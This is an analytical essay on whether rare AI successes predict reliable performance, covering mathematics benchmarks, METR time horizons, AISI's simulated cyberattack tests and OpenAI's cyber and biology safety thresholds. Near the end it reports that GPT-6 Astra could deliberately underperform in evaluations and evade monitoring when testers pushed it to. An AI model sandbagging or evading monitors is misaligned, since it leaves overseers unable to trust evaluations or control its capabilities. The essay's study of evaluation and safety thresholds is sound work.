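Nobody knows how hard an open problem is, which makes open problems awkward test items. First Proof avoids this by using problems that mathematicians have met in their own research and solved, but without publishing the solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the first round, in early 2026, as an informal experiment in which anyone could try ten such problems. In the second round, between March and June, the organisers themselves ran four AI systems on ten new problems. Thirty experts refereed the resulting 39 proofs without knowing which system had written each one.

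Seven of the ten problems received a passing proof from at least one system. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system got six or seven right, while ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five. The scores are ranges because some proofs had flaws on the border between minor and serious. The best system, built by academics at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, used the same ChatGPT model at its core but could also consult other companies' models when it got stuck. The two extra correct answers therefore came from the harness and the other models.

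The errors were also spread unevenly across the four systems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused the refereed proofs to test automatic graders, but left out all of one system's proofs because each contained so many errors. By Tao's account, compute mostly cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Howlett reports that in some cases a system ran up almost $1,000 in costs and still got the wrong answer.

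A mathematician who saw only First Proof would expect the best AI systems to solve more than half of the research problems they meet, while one who saw only FrontierMath Erdős would expect them to solve 3%. Both counts are fair and include the failures. First Proof's problems have short proofs that one person had already found, and its referees accept ordinary prose. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked problems that had mostly gone unsolved for decades, and the models have to write their proofs in Lean. The two results fit different versions of Tao's template, and neither test is a random sample of what mathematicians work on.

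*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) summarises the results of the third round of First Proof, held in October 2026. Each system had one attempt of up to 24 hours at each of ten new problems. ProofCouncil solved nine, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and the open-weight system Humanize none. We can't treat the rise from six or seven to nine as pure progress, because both the problems and the systems had changed. Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit a proof for five problems, and three of the five proofs it did submit were correct. A user with no expert to check the proofs may care more about that proportion than about the total solved.

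*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on ordinary conjectures from ordinary papers, which neither First Proof nor FrontierMath Erdős does. The study drew 200 recent papers at random and took one open conjecture from each. The conjectures went first to GPT-5.6 Sol, the unresolved ones then went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still remaining went to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The three passes produced 82, 26 and 17 claimed resolutions respectively, for a total of 125. The median cost of an attempt was below $2 in every pass.

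No expert has checked the results behind the claimed resolution rate of more than 60%, which at that price would be far better than the results on FrontierMath Erdős. Jenne and colleagues had a new instance of the same model review each argument, and 84% passed. The new instance may miss errors that the original made, so the true figure could be lower.

Many of the claimed results were also of little interest even if correct. Seventy of the 125 were counterexamples. Of those from the first two passes that survived review, roughly 60% were objects that any specialist would try early. One was a graph with a single vertex, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". In such cases, whoever posed the conjecture had probably forgotten to exclude a trivial case, so the counterexample didn't settle the question they meant to ask. By the third pass, after the easy cases had gone, the counterexamples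 typically needed more involved constructions or arguments, and proofs outnumbered them.

Lean would not have detected the single-vertex problem, because a valid proof can refute a badly worded statement. Someone has to compare each formal statement with the original problem, as Bloom did for the FrontierMath Erdős problems that Epoch formalised with AI.

FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch benchmark, instead has 50 problems whose solutions are objects, such as graphs or polynomials, that are hard to find but easy for a program to check. After an AI system first solved one of these problems, other models solved it too in a common harness. This partly provides the controls that Hoel asked for. It suggests that the ability was not specific to one model or to the setup behind the first success, although the later models may have seen the solution if it was public by then. On FrontierMath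 Erdős, by contrast, only one of the five models solved any problems.

Failures on FrontierMath: Open Problems are harder to interpret than failures on FrontierMath Erdős. A model can score on FrontierMath Erdős by disproving a conjecture, but it can't score on Open Problems if the object a problem asks for doesn't exist. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so a perfect system would score between 60% and 90%. In July 2026 Epoch also removed two problems because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions.

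### Seventeen of the 68

In May 2026, Hoel asked why many more open problems weren't being solved if existing models were so close to solving them. Five months later, many more were. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematics produced by AI. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, and describes mathematicians across the world as still trying to digest them.

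The release included solutions to many of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, according to the page that tracks Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. Epoch's own attempts with GPT-6 Astra solved five of these, so others solved at least the remaining twelve.

Both of the release's headline numbers count only successes, so we can't tell from them how many problems the model tried and failed to solve. The papers also outnumber the problems by almost two to one, so 722 is the wrong figure to quote for problems solved. Bloom's list partly makes up for the missing failures, because he published it more than a month before the release. If OpenAI tried its model on all 68 conjectures, the model solved at most 17 of them, or 25%. That would be a large advance on 3%, but to treat it as a benchmark score we would need to know the budget, the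 number of attempts and any human help. The list was also public, so OpenAI could have put extra effort into problems that it knew people were watching.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports that many of the papers come with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warns that results without them may contain errors. Anyone can verify the Lean proofs without trusting OpenAI. But the model isn't public, so nobody outside the company can rerun it on a problem to see how often it succeeds, or test it on a new list of problems chosen in advance.

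The published solutions will also change what FrontierMath Erdős can measure. As of 29 October, all the models Epoch had evaluated that had public knowledge cutoffs had cutoffs of June 2026 or earlier, before anyone had solved any of the 68 conjectures. Later models may learn the solutions in training. Epoch plans to remove conjectures solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. If it removes all 17 solved conjectures, the remaining 51 will be harder on average than the original list, and GPT-6 Astra's score on them is zero.

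## Do first solves turn into reliable performance?

In October 2025 Epoch AI argued that a first solve is an early sign of reliable performance. If current models can produce the right ideas for a problem even once, later models are more likely to solve it regularly.

Contest results suggest the same distinction between occasional and regular success. On four AIME problems rated 6 for difficulty, GPT-5 scored 69%, but it solved each of them at least once in four tries. Epoch AI therefore attributes the missing 31 points to a lack of reliability, not capability. On 15 of the harder problems from HMMT, a student-run contest, GPT-5 scored 78% and solved all but one at least once. If Epoch is right, later models could close most of the gap to a perfect score without learning any new mathematics.

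### Splitting a gain in two

Epoch's proposed test checks whether any earlier model had solved the extra problems behind a higher score. Problems that an earlier model had solved count as gains in reliability, and the rest count as new capability.

Epoch suggested this split for FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, but nobody seems to have published it. By March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 50%, below the 57% of problems that at least one model had solved by October 2025, so the whole gain since October could have come from problems that some model had already solved. We can't tell from the overall scores whether it did.

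Epoch has published enough Tier 4 data to work out part of the split. The table shows the best single run at each date and the number of problems that at least one model had solved by then.

| Date | Best single run | Solved at least once by any model |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about 5% | 3 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, 13% (6 of 48) | 9 of 48 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 31% (15 of 48) | 17 of 48 |
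| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 38% (18 of 48) | 20 of 48 |
| September 2026, corrected problems | GPT-6 Astra, 97.6% (40 of 41) | all |

The July figures come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The corrected tier has 43 problems, but two are public, so the September score covers only the other 41.

Up to March, the best single run kept solving more problems than all the models had solved across all their runs two or three months earlier. By October, the models had solved nine problems between them, and in January GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in one run. The combined total in January was 17, and in March GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 in one run.

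A model can beat a benchmark record by solving more of the problems that models have solved before, by solving new ones, or both. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models had solved 13 problems before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, and that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of these and four new ones. The previous record was 19%, or nine problems, all of them among the 13. GPT-5.2 Pro therefore beat the record by six problems, two from solving more of the 13 and four from solving problems that no model had solved before.

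In March, by contrast, two of the three problems GPT-5.4 Pro gained over GPT-5.2 Pro were gains in reliability. Epoch AI counted 20 solved problems after the GPT-5.4 runs, 18 of which had been solved before. GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of those 18, while GPT-5.4 Pro solved 17 of them and one new problem. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have found a 2011 preprint for the new problem, and it is debatable whether solving it was a new capability.

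These counts are small, but they support Epoch's claim about first solves. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 85% of the problems that some model had solved before and 11% of the others. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 94% and 3%, respectively. Some of the previously solved problems were probably already easy for several models, so the rates would be lower for problems that a model had solved only once in many tries. A forecaster who used the list of solved problems to predict GPT-5.2 Pro's results would have been right about most of the list but missed the four that no model had solved before.

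One weakness of the split is that it depends on how many attempts the earlier models had. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. If it does, and its successor then solves the problem, we would wrongly count the solve as a new capability.

A benchmark score counts all newly solved problems equally, however hard they are. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025) discusses what it would mean if the next model scored 60% where o3-mini had scored about 30%. People who can't see the problems couldn't tell whether the new model was only slightly better, or whether o3-mini had already solved the unexpectedly simple problems and the rest required much deeper mathematics.

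The mathematicians who wrote the problems can sometimes help interpret a first solve. Joel Hass, whose Tier 4 problem GPT-5.2 Pro was among the first to solve, suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. Jay Pantone of Marquette University was less impressed by how GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 solved two of his problems, which no model had solved before. Their solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

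A problem by Pantone was also the last in Tier 4 to be solved. According to 量子位, he said that GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own, whereas earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts. So a first solve doesn't always show an early version of the ability that later models use. The three solutions known when Tier 4 launched relied on correct but poorly justified assumptions, and they would have been a bad guide to how models solved the tier a year later.

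### How much did the correction add?

The best score on Tier 4 rose by 60 points between March and September 2026, but Epoch corrected the benchmark during that time. The best way to measure the correction's effect is to compare the same model's scores on both versions. GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old version and 72.5% on the new one, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version, another 25 points higher. On these figures, the correction accounts for about three fifths of the difference between GPT-5.5's old score and GPT-6 Astra's.

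That proportion applies only to GPT-5.5. Correcting a problem's answer key doesn't help a model that can't solve the problem, so the correction would have raised the scores of the July 2025 models only a little. It may also have favored GPT-5.5 in particular. 量子位 reports that Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems before mathematicians checked them, and a model is best at spotting a wrong answer key when it can find the right answer itself.

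GPT-6 Astra solved at least eight private problems that no model had solved by March and whose answers had been right all along. Epoch corrected 12 of the 41 private problems and left 29 unchanged. Models had solved 20 of the 41 by March, so even if all 20 were among the unchanged problems, nine unchanged problems remained unsolved. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41, so it missed at most one of those nine.

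Scores on the corrected version are easier to compare with one another. OpenAI lists 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. 量子位 reports 90.2% for Claude Fable 5, one problem more than OpenAI's figure. OpenAI uses each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, which makes all of them look slightly better.

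Naskręcki's problem, which GPT-5.4 solved in one of eleven runs, has very probably become routine. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in the run behind its 97.6% score, so it solved Naskręcki's unless that was the one it missed or was among the seven that Epoch removed. In January, another Tier 4 author thought that models failed on his problem because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. If his problem is still in the set, at least one model has since overcome that obstacle.

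OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering benchmark, can be split in a similar way, and here the test did not change between models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, while GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt. Tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve within four attempts account for at most 12.8 points of the 32.1-point gain. At least 19.3 points came from tasks that it failed four times, although it might have solved some of those with more attempts.

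Problems that a model has solved once tend to become regular successes, but they account for only part of the next models' gains, and on SRE-Bench they were the smaller part.

### From half the time to four times in five

Tier 4 scores can't tell us how long it takes for occasional success to become dependable, because Epoch ran most models only once or twice. METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, are more useful for this. METR gets them by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks that are mostly in software. In a simple form of the curve, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

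P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), so when b is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the curve is flatter, the fraction is smaller.

The next table gives both horizons as METR first published them in 2025. METR has since changed its set of tasks, so these figures don't match its current ones. The last column estimates how long the 80% horizon would take to reach the model's present 50% horizon if both doubled every four months, roughly the pace of recent years.

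| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 8 months |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 10 months |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes | 5.1 | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 | 14 months |

The lag is the number of doublings between the two horizons multiplied by the doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes has to double almost exactly twice to reach its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. With the slower doubling time of seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025, its lag would be 14 months instead of eight. Someone who needs a system to succeed four times in five can therefore expect to wait about a year after the first system that succeeds half the time.

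Claude Opus 4.5 shows that the 50% and 80% horizons don't have to rise together. Its 50% horizon was almost twice that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, but its 80% horizon was slightly shorter. It did comparatively well on the longest tasks but was no more dependable on short ones. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty, so this comparison is very uncertain. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would be no better for comparing the two horizons, because they varied so much with how cheating was treated.

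An 80% horizon also doesn't measure how consistently a model solves any one task, since the model could reach 80% by always solving the same four tasks out of five.

Rabanser and colleagues found that repeatability had improved much more slowly than accuracy. This doesn't rule out that first solves later become reliable, because average consistency can stay flat even when they do.

Suppose an old model always solves 40 of 100 tasks, solves 20 half the time and never solves the other 40. Its successor always solves the first 60, solves 20 of the remaining 40 half the time and never solves the last 20. Accuracy has risen from 50% to 70%, and the successor reliably solves every task the old model solved only half the time. But average consistency is the same, because each model has 20 tasks it solves half the time. Evaluators would have to follow individual tasks from one model to the next to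 find out whether occasional successes become reliable.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the 80% horizon of OpenAI's models on the company's own research tasks had stayed flat from January to July. This reading is disputed, but if it is right, it would be the clearest sign that dependable performance can stall while first solves in mathematics accumulate. A flat 80% horizon is still compatible with a rising 50% horizon, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show. The period also ends before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the model that made the largest gains on Tier 4.

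### Is the record too favourable?

Developers know which benchmarks people watch and can train for them. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 50% on the Tier 4 problems withheld from OpenAI and 18% on the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the withheld problems. But training on similar problems would help with both groups.

Even when a benchmark is completely secret, a company may happen to buy training tasks that closely resemble the hidden ones, as Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, points out in an Epoch AI podcast. If first solves on Tier 4 became dependable because companies worked hard on that sort of mathematics, we should expect the same only in other fields where they make a similar effort. In a field that no company trains for, a success like the first solve may remain rare for much longer.

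The systems in the Tier 4 series also had different tools and budgets. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by hand in OpenAI's web app, while the September figure comes from OpenAI's own tests. Epoch has warned that OpenAI's FrontierMath scores may be higher than Epoch's because OpenAI uses a more powerful harness or more computation.

GPT-5's scores give a rough idea of how much a higher token limit helps. It scored 25% on Tiers 1 to 3 with Epoch's old limit of 100,000 tokens and 29% with ten times as many. It had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so running out of tokens can explain at most three of the four points, and chance could easily account for the rest.

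Results can depend heavily on the harness around a model. AgentWiki reports that Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which coordinates several agents, solved 23 problems (48%) in the old Tier 4, three more than all models combined had solved by March. A buyer who gets only the underlying model can't count on the same result.

Benchmarks that AI systems solve quickly also get more attention than the others. The Remote Labor Index consists of real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, and people judge whether the client would have accepted the AI's work. At the time of the podcast, AI systems weren't close to succeeding on most of these jobs. Burnham mentions a system that was asked to draw the Superman logo and submitted an unrecognisable blob. Systems may have improved since then, but someone who looked only at Tier 4 wouldn't have known that such jobs were still far out of reach.

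## When is one success enough to act on?

Whether a system that succeeds one time in ten is worth using depends on how much time and money it takes to run each attempt and check the answer, and on how much damage an unnoticed wrong answer does.

Suppose each attempt costs c, each check costs k, and the system succeeds with probability p. Someone keeps trying until a check confirms a right answer. They pay c + k for an attempt, and with probability 1−p they are back where they started. The expected total cost E is therefore

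E = (c + k) + (1−p) × E

which gives

E = (c + k) / p

At a success rate of 10%, each success costs, on average, as much as ten attempts and ten checks. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure but leaves out the cost of checking. Because the cost per success is infinite when a model can never solve a problem, the paper uses the cost of the best model or of a human expert for each problem, whichever is lower.

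If nobody checks, the user acts on every answer, right or wrong. Let V be the gain from a right answer and L the loss from an undetected error. An unchecked attempt is then worth, on average,

pV − (1−p)L − c

A user who checks can discard wrong answers, so a checked attempt is worth pV − c − k. Checking is therefore worthwhile whenever k is less than (1−p)L.

A hypothetical system has a 10% success rate at each of two jobs. One is to find a school timetable without clashes, which a simple program can check. The other is to calculate how thick a steel beam must be, which an engineer has to check by hand. The amounts in the table are invented.

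| | Timetable | Steel beam |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt (c) | $5 | $5 |
| Cost of a check (k) | $1 | $300 |
| Gain from a right answer (V) | $500 | $500 |
| Loss from an undetected error (L) | $200 | $20,000 |
| Value of an unchecked attempt | −$135 | −$17,955 |
| Value of a checked attempt | $44 | −$255 |
| Cost per success, with checks | $60 | $3,050 |
| Success rate needed without checks | 29% | 98% |
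| Success rate needed with checks | 1.2% | 61% |

The school should use the system and check every timetable. The engineer shouldn't use it, because ten checks cost far more than one right answer is worth. Without checks, the system would have to be right about 98% of the time for her to break even.

These figures are reliable only if the success rate is known. If the school has seen only one success in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.25% to 44.5%, which corresponds to a cost per success of between $13 and $2,400. The 10% may also be an average that includes timetables the system never solves. The school should therefore limit how much it spends on any one timetable before giving the job to a person.

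Searching for security flaws is a real task that resembles the timetable. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for flaws in a test copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. A false alarm in such a search mostly wastes some of an engineer's time, while one real flaw can justify the whole search.

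### When the user is an attacker

An attacker is often in a similar position to the school. A break-in either works or it doesn't, so checking the result takes almost no effort, and a failed attempt may cost little more than the computing.

AISI has built a simulated corporate network in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

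In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the test in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at this test. If chance had divided the nine successes between the two models, one of them would have had at least six about 37% of the time.

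For many decisions, uncertainty about a system's exact success rate hardly matters. If a system succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the 95% interval for its success rate is about 7% to 65%. Even at 7%, someone with ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Attempts at this test are also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a full-length run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, but gives no price for Mythos Preview. At $85 a run and a 30% success rate, each success would cost less than $300 on average. A low price doesn't help if the model never finishes, though, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier.

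These results come from a simulated network with no active defenders or defensive software. The simulation starts after the attacker has gained access, and it doesn't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In May, AISI repeated that its results don't show how these abilities would carry over to defended real systems.

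Defenders can lower the chance that any attempt succeeds, and they can also make failure expensive. Suppose each failed attempt gets the attacker locked out for good with probability d. Every attempt then ends in success, in a lockout or in another try, and the chance of eventually succeeding is

p / (p + (1−p)d)

With no lockouts, an attacker with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will eventually succeed. If half of the failures lead to a lockout, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 18%. Lockouts protect a single network better than they protect networks overall, because an attacker who doesn't care which network they break into can move on to another.

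### What a failed test leaves open

AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, involves industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. In May the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

Since the two versions differ, we can't conclude that the April version could have succeeded with more help. But a government that relied on the April failure would have had outdated information within weeks, even though no new model had been released.

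The same model sometimes does better when the conditions change. On a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI normally limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt too. On the corporate network, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

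Evaluators also can't assume that a model will keep behaving as it did in a test. Epoch AI points out that testing before release can't establish the upper limit of a model's ability if the model gets better at a task by repeating it. Epoch AI has tested for this kind of learning by having models play a long board game repeatedly, and has so far found little or none.

A model could also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. They make a low score somewhat harder to trust, though they don't show that Astra hides its abilities unprompted.

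A failed test is still useful, because if a model fails many attempts with a large budget and good tools, an attacker using it with fewer resources will probably fail too, for now. The evaluator has to repeat the test when budgets grow or tools improve.

### What triggers a safety threshold?

AI developers have written rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

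- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity, and develop working ways to exploit them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Neither condition includes a success rate. The word "can" suggests that rare successes might count, but "many" means that breaking into one system would not satisfy the first condition. In the terms used for mathematics benchmarks, the first condition requires breadth but not necessarily repeatability.

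OpenAI doesn't decide on test scores alone either. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability level. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, then reviews the results. It can find that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or ask for deeper study, such as attacks led by human experts. The decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations. *Preparedness Framework* notes that the reports behind these reviews parallel those in Anthropic's safety policy.

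Because tests can miss abilities, the framework calls for evaluators to use the best available tools and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and then to treat the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

OpenAI applied these rules to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. Even without that classification, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an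 agent.

Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold. By then the company had several kinds of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.
- Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in a browser component that became public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
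- In assessments led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and combined them into working attacks.

The new flaws are individual successes, and OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts they took. They are still good evidence, because an exploit that works on current software can't come from a leaked answer key or a generous grader. But they cover only one browser and one operating system, not "many" systems. To conclude that the threshold was met, OpenAI had to rely on expert judgement, its benchmark scores or evidence it hasn't published.

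Neither one success nor a fixed success rate triggered the Critical designation by itself. The two announcements also require different levels of proof. A company needs only a serious doubt to say that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, but it needs evidence of that ability to say that a model meets the threshold.

The lower standard makes sense for early precautions because they are cheaper. Suppose a precaution costs S and would prevent a harm of size H that otherwise has probability q. The precaution is worth taking if qH > S, or equivalently q > S/H. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the harm would cost $200 billion, a probability above 0.1% justifies a temporary restriction costing $200 million. Withholding the model permanently, at a cost of perhaps $20 billion, would require a probability above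 10%. A single surprising success might easily justify the temporary restriction without justifying permanent withholding.

### A threshold that one success cannot test

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. No single success can show this, because the novice might have succeeded without the model. Researchers need a comparison group to measure the difference.

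Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such an experiment in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on five laboratory tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

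The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Those five learned from web searches and videos, so if we had watched only one of the four, we might have concluded too quickly that a chatbot had given a novice a dangerous skill.

The result is a reason not to rely on benchmarks, because leading models had outperformed experts on benchmark questions about laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. The models frequently gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A low success rate is much less useful to a novice at a laboratory bench than to someone attacking a computer network, because each laboratory attempt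 takes days and a wrong answer is hard to spot.

But the trial could have missed a real effect, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

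The trial is also out of date, since its newest models came out in August 2025. Its participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and Hong and colleagues caution that the results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. A safety evaluator should treat the trial's failure to find a large effect like any other failed test, as evidence about the people and models it tested.

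### Would every threshold look crossed?

If one success is enough to raise an alarm, it may seem that every capable model will raise one. With enough attempts, a model will eventually succeed at something, and grading errors also become more likely. If a grader wrongly passes one failed attempt in a thousand, a model that fails all 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks will still be credited with at least one success about 63% of the time. Developers would restrict every model, and people would learn to ignore the warnings.

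Those restrictions have drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards for Astra will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. OpenAI's framework therefore asks for tests with both high precision, meaning that most alarms are justified, and high recall, meaning that the tests miss few dangerous models. Counting any success as an alarm raises recall but lowers precision.

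AI models have not crossed every threshold so far. AISI ran Claude Opus 4.6 through its simulated corporate attack ten times with the full budget, and the model never finished. Several earlier models also failed in every run. Mythos Preview would have been the first model to trigger a rule based on a single complete success. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical, although that model was already very capable at cyber tasks.

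The worry is more serious when a threshold doesn't specify the task or budget. "The model can carry out a cyberattack" is true of almost any model if the target is weak enough and the attempts are unlimited. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the targets, the budget and the number of attempts in advance. They should also confirm that a success is real and rerun the task, because a random grading error is unlikely to recur, while a model with a 30% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten reruns.

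Even a well-chosen test eventually stops being informative because all the leading models pass it. AISI expects this to happen to its undefended networks, and is building new ones with active monitoring and defenders who respond to attacks. Success against these networks would support a much stronger conclusion about real companies, and might justify precautions that the present results do not.
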